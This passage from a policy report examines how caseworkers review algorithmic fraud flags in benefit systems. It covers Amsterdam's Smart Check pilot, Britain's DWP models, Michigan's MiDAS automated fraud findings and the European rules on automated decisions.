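The city trained Smart Check on 3,400 past investigations. Staff had judged more than half of the cases in the training data worth investigating, but in ordinary work they selected only about 7%. A model trained on such data will greatly overestimate how many applications are wrong.

According to Lighthouse's figures, the original model flagged 34.6% of Dutch applicants, and 60.4% of those flags were right. It flagged 25.9% of the Dutch applicants who did not need investigating. These figures imply that nearly half of the Dutch applicants in the test data needed investigating, and that the model caught about 44% of them.

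Now suppose the same model scores 1,000 new applications, of which 70 need investigating.

| | Need investigating | Do not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 31 | 240 | 271 |
| Not flagged | 39 | 690 | 729 |
| Total | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

Precision falls from 60% to about 11%, although the model is no worse at telling the two kinds of application apart. The city would also investigate 271 people, whereas staff had chosen 70. These figures are rough, because staff may have missed some applications that needed investigating, but they show why a good test result can be a poor guide to how a model will perform in use. Lighthouse also thinks the city set the threshold too low in the pilot and could easily have raised it.

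The city had a harder time with bias. In the same data, the original model wrongly flagged 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones, but its flags on non-Dutch applicants were right more often (66.7% of the time, against 60.4%). The city decided that innocent people in each group should be equally likely to face a needless investigation, although an official who cared only about precision might have concluded that the model was too lenient towards non-Dutch applicants. It then reweighted past cases in the training data until the gap in wrongful flags had largely closed.

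The recorded share of applications needing investigation differed between the groups, so no adjustment could have satisfied every reasonable definition of fairness at once. Those records came from staff judgements, which the city admitted were partly subjective. If investigators had looked harder at foreigners in the past, the data would overstate how many of the foreigners' applications needed investigation.

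### How the model compared with staff

In internal tests, Smart Check was 20% more accurate than caseworkers at picking applications for scrutiny. The city then used it on nearly 1,600 live applications in mid-2023. Investigations increased, but the share that found something wrong was about the same as when staff worked without it.

Bias also returned, in the opposite direction. The adjusted model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others. The city had earlier tested its caseworkers' selections, which few agencies do before buying a system to replace their staff, and found that caseworkers also wrongly picked out women and Dutch nationals more often.

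Pulitzer Center reports that during the pilot a person reviewed each application at the same time as the model, but Lighthouse reports that the model fully replaced the old selection, so the city could no longer compare the two. This conflict matters for measuring deference because, if staff did make their own choice on every application, the city could count exactly how often they and the model disagreed, without anyone having to risk blame by entering an override. The Algorithm Register may explain the conflict, since it describes an officer checking applications that the model had already flagged. That check could also have produced a count of overrides, but none of these accounts gives one.

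Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He later said it would have been very difficult to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias, and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. Fear of blame can therefore protect claimants too, at least when a politician expects criticism for harming them. The project had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for consultants.

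Amsterdam then went back to selection by caseworkers, whose biases it had measured. It promised a report on those biases but had postponed it several times by mid-2025. According to the tool's public entry, last changed in September 2025, the model still chooses applications better than staff do. The city evidently wrote this before the pilot, and a reader who relied only on the official record would believe the opposite of what the pilot found.

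### Agencies that disclose less

France's benefits agency, CNAF, told Lighthouse that it had never audited its scoring model for bias. Campaigners are taking the agency to court, claiming that the model discriminates against people with low incomes and people with disabilities. *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (Feathers, 2023) recounts how officials in Rotterdam accidentally gave reporters key information about the city's fraud model. Denmark uses an algorithm called Really Single to predict whether people who claim benefits as single really are. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, reports that one of the algorithm's inputs is an "atypical" living pattern.

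These audits and disclosures don't show how French, Danish or Rotterdam caseworkers treat a flag. A bias audit examines the model, so a model can pass even when reviewers refuse every claim it flags, or fail even when careful reviewers catch most of its mistakes.

### Britain's advances model

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) hides the scores of its Universal Credit advances model from reviewers and mixes control cases into their queue. Before DWP had the model, all claimants had to attend an appointment in person to get an advance, so most people now avoid that delay. A refusal also does less damage than in many systems because, as DWP notes, the claimant can ask again and the underlying claim does not automatically end.

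Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, quotes a December 2025 letter in which DWP told MPs that staff had refused around 7,000 flagged requests over three years, with direct savings of less than £5 million. That is at most about £710 per refusal. But DWP's public record of the tool withholds the frequency and scale of its use, and without the number of flags, 7,000 refusals could mean that staff refused most flagged requests or only a small share of them.

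| If the model flagged, over three years | Staff refused | Staff cleared | Refusals among control cases, if a third as common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 requests | 70% | 30% | 23% |
| 35,000 requests | 20% | 80% | 7% |
| 100,000 requests | 7% | 93% | 2% |

The last column uses DWP's claim that the model is around three times as effective as random selection. DWP estimates that it loses between nothing and £60 million a year to fraud and error on £0.8 billion of advances, or at most 7.5%, which helps to narrow the range. If reviewers refused randomly chosen requests at about that rate, they would refuse around 22% of flagged ones and clear nearly four in five.

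This estimate could be well off. DWP's range covers money lost after all its checks, so the share of requests that are fraudulent when they arrive may be higher. Reviewers may also refuse honest people in both groups. Still, a refusal rate of 70% looks unlikely, because it would require staff to refuse nearly a quarter of requests picked at random. British reviewers therefore probably clear a large share of the requests the model selects, whereas Polish counsellors changed 0.58% of profiles. British reviewers may find it easier to clear these requests because they do not know that the model chose them.

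Sir Peter Schofield, then DWP's permanent secretary, told MPs that the department could not give precise statistics on fraudulent requests because it had no formal random enquiry programme, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026). The department could still publish how many flagged requests and how many control cases staff cleared, with any necessary caveats about the sample.

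The department says it keeps details secret because they could help fraudsters. That is a fair reason to hide the facts that raise a score, but DWP has also used it to withhold results. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* describes an assessment from February 2024 in which DWP blacked out which age groups the model flagged most. Officials said this would stop people gaming the system. In July 2025, DWP itself published results by age. The total number of flags would be even less useful to a fraudster, who cannot change it or learn from it what to put on a form.

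The 2025 results showed that flags were less reliable for some age groups, so the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) decided to retrain the model while continuing to use it. One reason it gave, which it called crucial, was that a human always reviews the evidence and makes the decision. Because human review is part of the official justification for using a model with known faults, DWP needs to show how reviewers actually behave.

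### Targeted Case Reviews

Advances are a small part of British fraud control. DWP's largest effort is the Targeted Case Review, in which staff re-examine existing Universal Credit claims. Stevens, in *DWP’s Targeted Case Review*, traces it to the pandemic, when DWP relaxed its checks on new claims and later reviewed 900,000 awards its risk unit had identified as the riskiest.

DWP is testing a machine-learning model to choose claims for these reviews. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* quotes a spokesperson's promise that decisions "will always be made by a DWP member of staff". The department will keep some of the selection criteria confidential. Dame Sarah Healey, the current permanent secretary, said it would consider alternatives if the model did not perform as expected.

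The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, says that only 21% of reviews find a payment error. According to Polish Express' *Inwazyjne kontrole osób na zasiłkach i emerytów. Nowe uprawnienia DWP*, the Lab also says that DWP carries out more than a million reviews a year and gives people 14 days to produce their evidence. If 21% of reviews find an error, about 790,000 of every million do not. The 21% counts errors of any kind, not only fraud, and is almost the same as the precision of the invented agency's flags.

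A better way of choosing claims could help honest claimants, depending on how DWP used it. If the new model doubled the share of reviews that find an error from 21% to 42%, DWP could find the same 210,000 errors with 500,000 reviews, and half a million fewer people would be reviewed. Or it could keep doing a million reviews and find 420,000 errors, while still putting 580,000 people with correct claims through the process. To show that the model had improved anything, DWP would also need to review some claims at random, because staff might find errors in close to 21% of any set of claims if they searched hard enough.

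The promise that staff will decide also covers decisions that involve very little judgement. Claimants may have only 14 days to find documents from years ago or risk losing their benefit. If a caseworker stops a payment because nothing arrived, a human has made the decision, but she has not decided whether the claim was right. She may not have deferred to the model either, since she may never have formed a view of the claim.

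Research on these reviews has so far relied on claimants' accounts. *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson, 2026), which describes itself as the first empirical study of the scheme, draws on interviews with 22 people who had been through a review. It questions whether the process can stay fair as it expands. Interviews with reviewers would be needed to learn how often they think a selection was pointless and what they do about it.

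### Child benefit and travel records

Britain's tax authority, HMRC, which pays child benefit, recently stopped payments to thousands of parents it suspected of leaving the country. It relied on a simple data match that was often wrong about where people were. Polish Express, drawing on reports in *The Guardian*, describes a family that never boarded its flight because a child had an epileptic seizure at check-in. Another parent had gone abroad to collect a husband's remains, and the records did not show that parent's return.

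HMRC had stopped benefit for 23,794 parents, 17,048 of whom turned out to be entitled to it. It had confirmed just over 1,100 as ineligible, and more than 5,500 cases remained open. Precision, the share of these parents who were actually ineligible, would be only about 28% if every open case proved ineligible, and about 5% if none did. These figures come from two newspapers and may not be exact, but a modest correction would still leave precision low.

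Polish Express blames the use of algorithms without a second human check. Such a check would have been fairly easy. The question was whether a parent was living in Britain, and a letter or a call to a school could often have answered it before the money stopped. HMRC expected the programme to save up to £350 million over five years. If every stopped payment counts as a saving, the total will look largest before anyone has checked with the parents and found which payments should be restored.

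### When the agency itself has something to lose

A caseworker's manager may be under much the same pressure as she is. In the United States, states face financial penalties under stricter Trump administration rules if their food-assistance programmes make too many payment errors. Marketplace reports that states are spending millions of dollars on untested AI systems to scan applications for likely mistakes before paying benefits.

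Whether a penalty for errors pushes staff towards suspicion depends on which errors it counts. If it counts underpayments and wrongful refusals as heavily as overpayments, a state gains nothing by turning honest people away. But a penalty might count only mistakes in payments the state has made. A state with 1,000 doubtful applications, 200 of them from ineligible households, could then keep all 200 errors off its record by refusing every application, and the 800 wrongful refusals would not count as errors. A caseworker there who overrode a flag would risk her state's money as well as her own reputation.

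South Africa's social security agency, Sassa, pays grants to about 28 million people and must carry out verification measures set by the National Treasury to receive its operating budget, according to a researcher quoted in Business Day. The measures include checks against records from banks, credit bureaus and other government bodies. The finance minister expects better targeting and authentication of grants to save R3 billion.

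Kelle Howson of the Institute for Economic Justice doubts that Sassa can save R3 billion over the planned two years. Sassa cancelled 70,000 grants in 2025/26, which saved R44 million a month, or about R630 per grant. At that rate, it would have to cancel roughly 200,000 grants on the first day and keep them cancelled for the full two years. If there is not enough fraud to find, staff can save that much only by cancelling grants for other reasons.

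Howson says most cancellations already have another reason, which is that the beneficiary did not complete the review. Some could not afford the journey and some never received the notice. Her institute also found that 54% of exclusions based on bank records in an earlier scheme, the Covid-19 relief grant, were mistaken. She is a critic of the Treasury's policy, and these are her institute's estimates. But the arithmetic about the savings target uses Sassa's own figures, and it suggests the agency would struggle to meet that target if its staff made many overrides.

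British officials also have to deliver savings. Auditors have qualified DWP's accounts for 37 years in a row because of fraud and error. WiredGov's *DWP warned over extensive new bank account check powers* reports that DWP has said cutting overpayments from 3.3% of spending to 2.8% by 2028-29 would be "impressive", while the Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending for parliament, wants something more ambitious. But the committee also pressed DWP about 26,000 carers whom it had incorrectly recorded as overpaid.

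Public finance forecasts include the expected savings from case reviews before the reviews take place. According to a House of Commons transcript, Schofield told MPs that the latest forecast for fraud and error reflected what DWP's measures should achieve if it carried them out effectively. He had also told them that case reviews initially returned £7 for every £1 spent, but DWP later corrected this to say that it had initially expected that return. Robodebt's managers were in a similar position, and resisted proper checks because the budget already included the money.

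Caseworkers also notice how their department talks about flags. In October 2026 DWP began asking banks to flag accounts that may break benefit rules. Its announcement, *Government unleashes £1.2 billion crackdown as part of anti-fraud drive*, opens by putting "benefits cheats" on notice and gives the expected savings. Further down it explains that a flag does not indicate fraud or wrongdoing. This is correct, and a caseworker ought to rely on it, but she may reasonably wonder which part of the announcement matters more to her manager.

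### The missing count

Agencies readily say that a person makes the decision. DWP has said so about its advances model and its case reviews, and Amsterdam said so about Smart Check. But in December 2025 a minister told parliament that DWP does use automated decision-making in some areas and tells people when it has done so (Parallel Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2025). Even where the claim is true, it describes a step in a procedure, and the Polish system had that step too.

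| | Smart Check, Amsterdam | Advances model, DWP | Case review trial, DWP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the worker see a score or reason? | The model was designed to explain its flags | No | Not disclosed in the announcement |
| What share of flags is right? | About the same as staff selection, which was below half | About three times the rate among control cases | 21% of reviews find an error, according to outside researchers |
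| Are there comparison cases? | Accounts of the pilot conflict | Yes | Not disclosed in the announcement |
| How often do staff disagree? | No count in the city's register entry | No count in DWP's public record | No count in the announcement |

Each of Britain's transparency records has a space for human review where the missing figures could go, but DWP uses it to list safeguards without giving any numbers. According to Computer Weekly's *UK government lacks ambition to fight tax fraud, says PAC* (2026), the government had published 125 records by March 2026, and only 11 mentioned fraud. DWP's record of the advances model leaves 17 fields blank under an exemption from freedom of information law. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, told Trendall that, unlike with an ordinary information request, nobody can appeal against the use of that exemption in a transparency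 record.

A published override rate would be an improvement, but it could still mislead. Suppose two offices each receive the invented agency's 5,000 flags, 4,000 of them on correct claims, and each clears half, so both report an override rate of 50%. In one, staff read the files well, and all 2,500 claims they clear are correct. In the other, staff clear every second file to get through the queue, so they release 500 wrong claims along with 2,000 correct ones.

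A second team could distinguish the two offices by re-deciding a few hundred files from each, some cleared and some refused, without seeing the flag or the first decision. It would find almost no mistakes among the first office's clearances, but about a fifth of the second office's would be wrong. Checking the refusals would matter just as much, because 60% of the first office's and 80% of the second's would be refusals of correct claims. An agency that checked only clearances would rate the first office highly and miss the 1,500 honest claimants that office had refused.

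## Legal requirements for human review and how they have worked

British and Dutch agencies say that staff decide what happens to a flagged claim, but they publish little about how. For almost two years, Michigan's unemployment agency let a computer make thousands of fraud findings with no staff involved. A court settlement and a state law then required people to take part in these findings. The agency also re-examined its old findings, including many that an investigator had handled, so Michigan has figures comparing findings with and without an investigator.

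### Michigan removes its reviewers

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency was in financial trouble before it automated fraud control. It owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, according to an explainer by the University of Michigan (2024). Around that time, the state's auditor general found that the agency might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments and had not collected fraud penalties for more than three years.

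In October 2013 the agency introduced a $47 million system called MiDAS. Gilman reports that it also laid off a third of its staff, including nearly the whole fraud investigation unit. When MiDAS found a discrepancy, it posted a questionnaire to the claimant's online account and allowed ten days for a reply. It searched up to six years of records, so many of the people it flagged no longer claimed benefits and had no reason to log in. The agency did not email, write to or phone them about the questionnaire.

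MiDAS recorded fraud when no reply came, and also after some replies. *Michigan unemployment system designed to slow payments working all too well*, by the Sugar Law Center, a legal group that sued the state, gives the example of a claimant who picked "I needed the money" from a menu of explanations.

MiDAS also averaged a person's quarterly earnings over the weeks of the quarter, which created the same kind of false discrepancy as Robodebt's averaging.

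With the 400% penalty, a person accused of wrongly receiving $1,000 owed $5,000 plus interest. Claimants had thirty days to appeal, but the agency often sent its letters to the wrong address and left more than 90% of calls to its help line unanswered. Gilman takes much of this account from a 2019 appeals ruling on whether a lawsuit could proceed. The ruling relied partly on the claimants' own allegations.

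MiDAS looked like a success by the measures the agency had been failing on. In one year, suspected fraud rose fivefold, and the penalties the state collected rose from $3 million to $69 million.

### How many findings were wrong

MiDAS accused more than 40,000 people between October 2013 and August 2015. Some totals are larger because they count cases, and one person could have several. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports 53,633 cases, while the agency's final figures cover 49,910 people.

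The widely quoted 93% error rate comes from a review of 22,427 cases, according to the Associated Press (2017). The 2019 appeals ruling attributes that review to the auditor general, but Gilman's own text and Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* both say the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency conducted it. The agency is more likely to be the source. In its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), officials described a review of more than 20,000 computer-decided cases in 2016 as part of their own programme.

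The confusion may come from a similar number, a 92% error rate based on appeals. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the state auditor separately found this rate in February 2016.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency finished its review in August 2017 and published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

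| How the agency had reached its fraud finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The 93% figure therefore overstates the error rate for all the computer's findings. If the first 22,427 cases were among the 40,195, the agency reversed about 75% of the rest.

A claimant could also still owe money after a fraud finding was reversed. The agency said that in most reversals the person had been overpaid but had not intended fraud. Such a person might still have owed the original $1,000, but not the $4,000 penalty.

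Gilman's article puts the number of accused people who went bankrupt at "more than a thousand" in one place and over 11,000 in another. The smaller number has better support. According to a statement from the Michigan House Democrats, the agency disclosed 1,100 bankruptcies, and a lawyer for the claimants gave Michigan Public the same number (2020). The larger figure may be a misprint. Neither figure shows how many of these people would have gone bankrupt anyway.

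### What the investigators added

Findings that an investigator had handled were about half as likely to be reversed as those the computer made alone. This is the most direct comparison available of fraud decisions with and without staff, and it supports involving them. But their involvement was still a weak safeguard, because about 9,900 of the 22,589 findings they handled (44%) were mistaken.

The agency did not refer cases at random, so investigators may have received the stronger ones. But the table covers only cases that ended in a fraud finding and leaves out any that investigators cleared, so investigators may have prevented more errors than it shows.

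An earlier release gives the best clue to why staff let so many mistakes stand. By May 2017 the agency had re-examined 14,454 cases in which staff had originally had some involvement, and reversed 6,872 of them. In 72% of the reversals, or about 4,950 cases, the agency had originally averaged quarterly wages, and the average still led to an accusation despite the staff involvement.

This doesn't prove that the investigators trusted the computer. Averaging was the agency's practice, so they may have thought they had to accept it. They may also have lacked weekly wage figures, or the time to ask employers for them after so many colleagues had lost their jobs. Requiring human review would not by itself have solved any of these problems.

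### Who objected, and what followed

Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who ran the agency's policy unit, later testified that he had advised against the decision rules MiDAS used to find fraud but that his advice "went unheeded", according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*. The court could not tell whether he had given the advice to Sharon Moffett-Massey, who became director in April 2014, her predecessor, or both. As a defendant in the lawsuit, Geskey had good reason to stress his objections. He had also drafted the agency's letter to the federal government defending automated findings.

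Other staff had more success. Moffett-Massey switched off the automatic findings around August 2015 after employees told her the system was finding fraud too often. Gilman also credits federal pressure, a class action and press attention. The employees' warning may have worked because the director already had these other reasons to listen.

In September 2015 the US Department of Labor told Moffett-Massey that an automated system may not make a fraud determination. She replied that her staff had found no such limit in the regulations. The Department formally found a violation that November.

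Administrative law judges heard claimants' appeals. They were outside the agency and could reject its evidence. One judge wrote that the evidence would be "laughable" if the matter were not so serious. FOX 17's *Judge expresses frustration with unemployment agency, plus there's a 23,000 case backlog* (2015) describes another judge, Marten Garn, questioning an agency representative during a hearing.

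According to a *Detroit Free Press* report that Gilman cites, agency managers repeatedly complained about critical judges to a senior official in the hearing system, who then pressured the judges. Gilman does not report that any judge lost their post. But if judges soften their criticism, investigators are less likely to learn which of their findings were wrong.

Few cases reached a judge. Appeals resolved 4,955 of the fraud cases from this period, while the agency reviewed 62,784 that nobody had appealed, so only about 7% of these cases went through the process most likely to expose a mistake. In the model of blame described earlier, this lowers the chance that anyone traces a wrongful fraud case to the worker.

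The officials in charge faced limited consequences. The state reassigned Moffett-Massey to special projects in January 2017. Two years later, a federal appeals court ruled that the claimants could sue officials because "every reasonable agency employee" should have known that the penalties required adequate notice, according to the Associated Press' *State loses key ruling in lawsuit over bogus jobless fraud* (2019). By 2023 the case had narrowed to four people whose benefits the state had not cut off immediately. Geskey and Moffett-Massey won because the four had not shown that the procedures violated clearly established law, as Sutton explains in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023).

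### Michigan requires a person again

In February 2017 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency settled a federal lawsuit brought by the Sugar Law Center and several residents. It agreed to stop automated fraud findings and have a person review every allegation. The agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) reports that officials also promised to make reasonable attempts to contact claimants, send findings by post as well as email, and delay collection while someone appealed a fraud finding.

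The governor had signed a law a few weeks earlier requiring a state worker to verify any fraud finding, according to WGVU News' *Michigan bars adjudicating fraud cases without human OK*. An earlier version of the bill barred findings based solely on a discrepancy identified by a computer, according to an analysis for the Michigan Legislature. Another analysis for the Legislature predicted that the bill would raise the agency's costs, partly because of human oversight, and reduce its income from penalties.

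The Michigan Legislature's *2016 PA 0522* (2016) also contained a less well-known rule that may protect claimants better, because a reviewer cannot satisfy it just by approving a finding. For benefit years starting on or after 1 May 2017, the agency needs weekly wage information from the employer before it can establish fraud from unreported earnings.

The May 2017 figures give a rough idea of its value. If the agency had never made the 4,950 or so findings that it reversed because of averaging, it would have reversed about 1,920 of the remaining 9,500. That would have cut the reversal rate from 47.5% to about 20%, even if investigators had trusted the system just as much and been no more willing to disagree with it.

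Human review did not end the disputes. According to the Sugar Law Center, answering "I needed the money" could still lead to an accusation in March 2020. Steve Gray, a former advocate for claimants who became the agency's director in 2019, told Bridge Michigan that staff were working around the clock to remove "roadblocks" from the system.

Gilman reports continuing litigation over allegations that the agency broke the 2017 settlement by improperly freezing benefits and demanding repayment. A court had removed some of these allegations from the case by March 2025.

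In a separate case, a state judge ordered the agency in 2022 to stop seizing money from people before their appeals had finished (Michigan Public, 2022). The order covered people the agency had found ineligible, whether or not it accused them of fraud. Gilman reports a $55 million settlement that was still awaiting final approval in 2025.

Compensation for the original accusations came slowly. The agency began refunding $20.8 million in 2017, but a class action over lost benefits and penalties was not settled until 2024, for $20 million. Dedyaev contrasts these nine years of litigation with the single administrative decision that had turned on automatic findings.

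### Europe's rule on automated decisions

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing. Applying this right to a fraud flag takes several steps.

First, there must be a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. Stopping a benefit clearly qualifies, but asking for one payslip might not. If a flag suspends payment before anyone has read the file, as happened with the Dutch childcare model, the suspension may itself be a significant automated decision, even if a caseworker reviews the case later.

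Article 22 also applies only to decisions that are solely automated. For such a decision, the agency needs one of three justifications: a contract that requires it, the person's explicit consent, or a law that authorises it and provides suitable safeguards. Benefit agencies would normally rely on a law, and the GDPR's preamble lists fraud monitoring among the things a law may authorise.

Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, an agency cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having an official approve every flag as a formality. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

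### A score that decides the case

The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA about the data behind her score. It told her the score and explained in general terms how it calculated scores, but withheld the details as a trade secret. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

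The Court ruled that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had observed that banks nearly always refused consumer loans to people with poor scores. If only the lender's final step counted, people would lose protection, because the lender could not explain how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

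This makes it legally relevant how much a worker actually defers to the score. An agency cannot rely only on an organisation chart that shows a person making the final decision, because a court may ask how much that decision depended on the score.

Suppose reviewers refuse 90% of a set of claims when they see a high fraud score, but only 15% of identical claims when they see no score. The score then changes the result in at least three-quarters of cases, and the agency could hardly deny that reviewers draw strongly on it. If they refuse 20% with the score and 15% without, the agency has a much better defence.

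A court will seldom have such a comparison and may have to use acceptance rates instead. The Polish counsellors accepted more than 99% of profiles, which would look damaging even if the profiles were accurate. An agency with an accurate system therefore has a reason to measure how often its flags are wrong.

The Court set no percentage at which reliance on a score becomes strong, and the case concerned a company that sold scores to separate lenders. Its reasoning probably matters when one benefit agency both produces and uses a score, but applying it there would extend the ruling. A flag that only opens an investigation is also further from a final decision than a score that leads almost automatically to refusal.

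### The AI Act and automation bias

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act treats AI systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output.

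The article explicitly requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. Another provision requires organisations using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. This second requirement partly helps a worker who cannot release a payment. Awareness alone is much less helpful to a worker who already distrusts the flag but fears her manager.

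These duties do not yet apply to benefit systems. A July 2026 article in the National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, reports that an amending law postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to benefit systems, and the later one to AI built into regulated products.

The Act may also not cover some of the systems that did the most harm. Its definition of AI is not meant to include software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. A data match that averages wages and applies a fixed tolerance could therefore fall outside Article 14, although the GDPR can still apply to it. Michigan's fraud findings came from programmed rules of roughly this kind.

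### Britain's looser rule

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR, the version of the GDPR that Britain kept after leaving the EU. The new rules treat a decision as solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which includes using personal data to predict a person's behaviour.

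For most personal data, the Act now allows significant automated decisions as long as the organisation tells people about the decision and lets them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. The government can make regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement.

When review happens only on request, part of the burden shifts to the claimant, who must notice the decision, understand it and object in time. Few of the people accused in Michigan did so. If a rule requires review before a payment stops, the claimant can benefit without doing anything.

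The change also makes DWP's assurance that staff decide on Universal Credit advances flagged by its model more important. If staff are meaningfully involved, the safeguards for solely automated decisions do not apply. The number of flagged requests that staff clear would help show whether they are.

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, says in its guidance that reviewers should weigh and interpret a recommendation rather than apply it routinely, and should have real influence over the result. In 2025 the Dutch data protection authority consulted on guidance that also considers working conditions, such as time pressure and unclear screens. Including these conditions is useful because a worker with 18 minutes per file may have full formal power to disagree but still be unable to form a view.

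### The case against relying on reviewers

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar Ben Green argues that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. According to Dedyaev's summary, Green's survey of 41 oversight policies shows that oversight often fails to provide meaningful control, and that a reviewer may legitimise the system's output without correcting it.

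Officials might hesitate to adopt a tool that makes many mistakes, but feel safe doing so if a person must approve each result. If that person can't catch the mistakes, the agency has adopted a bad tool because of a safeguard that doesn't work. Elish warns that the agency can then blame the reviewer when a claimant suffers. Green proposes requiring agencies first to justify using an algorithm at all, and then to produce evidence that people can oversee it as planned.

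DWP kept using its advances model while retraining it and cited human review as a crucial reason, which fits this concern. Michigan's investigators also let about 9,900 mistaken findings stand.

The same Michigan figures are also a reason to keep human review. The agency later reversed 85% of the findings made without an investigator, so removing people did not make it more cautious about its tool. Child protection staff in Allegheny also partly corrected a scoring fault they had not been told about. If a legislature dropped human review because it is imperfect, some claimants would lose the only person able to notice an error before their payments stopped.

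Another reply is that reviewers fail for reasons an agency can change. Gilman supports human oversight as one of several reforms, including testing systems before use and publishing data about them. In the Daily Press article *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026), Gilman argues that agency officials must bear final accountability and cannot simply blame a vendor or the AI.

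Both replies are compatible with Green's proposal, because they support keeping reviewers but don't justify assuming that an agency's reviewers are effective. Green's case is strongest against a rule that requires only a person's approval, and weaker against one like Michigan's requirement for weekly wages, which specifies what the agency must know before it accuses anyone.

### Would better review designs work?

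The blame model from earlier in the report can show which part of a worker's situation each remedy changes. In the original example, the worker thinks a flagged claim has a 20% chance of being wrong, and the table shows how much blame she can expect for each choice.

| Change to the original example | Cost of clearing | Cost of pursuing | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.50 | 0.40 | Pursue |
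| She studies the file first and lowers her estimate to 5% | 0.75 | 0.48 | Pursue |
| The agency adds 200 planted wrong flags to its 5,000 | 1.46 | 0.58 | Pursue |
| The agency mixes in 500 random unflagged claims | 1.41 | 0.41 | Pursue |
| Both mistakes have a 0.5 chance of tracing and a blame of 10 | 1.50 | 4.00 | Clear |
| Protection cuts the blame for a missed fraud from 10 to 2 | 0.70 | 0.40 | Pursue |
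| The same protection, with no effort to justify an override | 0.20 | 0.40 | Clear |

The numbers are invented, so the table can't be used to predict how many flags a real office would override. But it shows that a worker can still have a reason to defer after a remedy improves her knowledge or gives the agency better information.

**Judging the file before seeing the score** changes p, the caseworker's estimate of how likely the claim is to be wrong. It should help most if she has automation bias. Staff in Allegheny and Douglas worked in this order and often disagreed with the score, but no study there tested the effect of the order by itself. In fraud control, a claim's presence in the review queue would still make her suspicious.

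Planting wrong flags among a caseworker's cases mainly raises the chance that someone will trace a wrongful pursuit to her. The agency would use invented claims, or old ones with known answers, so that no family lost money during the test. Skitka's experiment with false prompts and the accidental Allegheny fault show that wrong advice can reveal deference, but neither shows whether planting wrong flags regularly would reduce that deference.

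Even if the agency noticed every planted claim she refused, as the table assumes, it would need about 1,200 plants, roughly a fifth of the enlarged queue, before she was better off clearing claims than refusing them. Fewer plants could still show how often staff follow wrong flags, and managers could use the results to improve training or withdraw a faulty rule. If managers instead punished each failure severely, staff might start clearing doubtful claims to protect themselves.

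Adding random unflagged cases to the queue slightly changes a reviewer's estimate of how likely a case is to be fraudulent, because the queue becomes less suspicious on average. These cases are mainly useful as a comparison, to test whether reviewers find faults merely because they expect them. DWP already uses control cases for its advances model, which shows that the method is practical, but it has not published evidence that they make reviewers more accurate. An agency must also protect the people it selects, since a random check can delay an honest claimant's payment.

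Counting both kinds of error equally changes how likely each mistake is to be traced and how much blame it brings. With both set to the values in the table, the caseworker would clear any claim she thought less than 45% likely to be wrong. The threshold is below 50% because justifying an override takes effort.

The experiments on accountability had mixed results, and none tested equal counting in a fraud office. Michigan is an example of what can happen without equal counting. Its agency collected far more in penalties while most of its computer-generated findings were wrong and few people appealed.

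An agency could reasonably count a false accusation more heavily than a missed overpayment, provided it also checked a sample of claims that staff had cleared. A missed overpayment of $1,000 costs the state $1,000, which the agency may recover later. A false accusation for the same amount could leave a person owing $5,000 under Michigan's penalties.

Protecting caseworkers who override the system reduces the blame they face for missing a fraud, and a shorter form reduces the effort of clearing a claim. Based on the table, an agency may need to do both, since with protection alone it would still be easier to pursue a claim than to clear it. There is little direct evidence. Staff in the larger Colorado trial faced no professional repercussions for ignoring the score and continued to use their own judgement, but the trial did not compare them with staff who did face repercussions.

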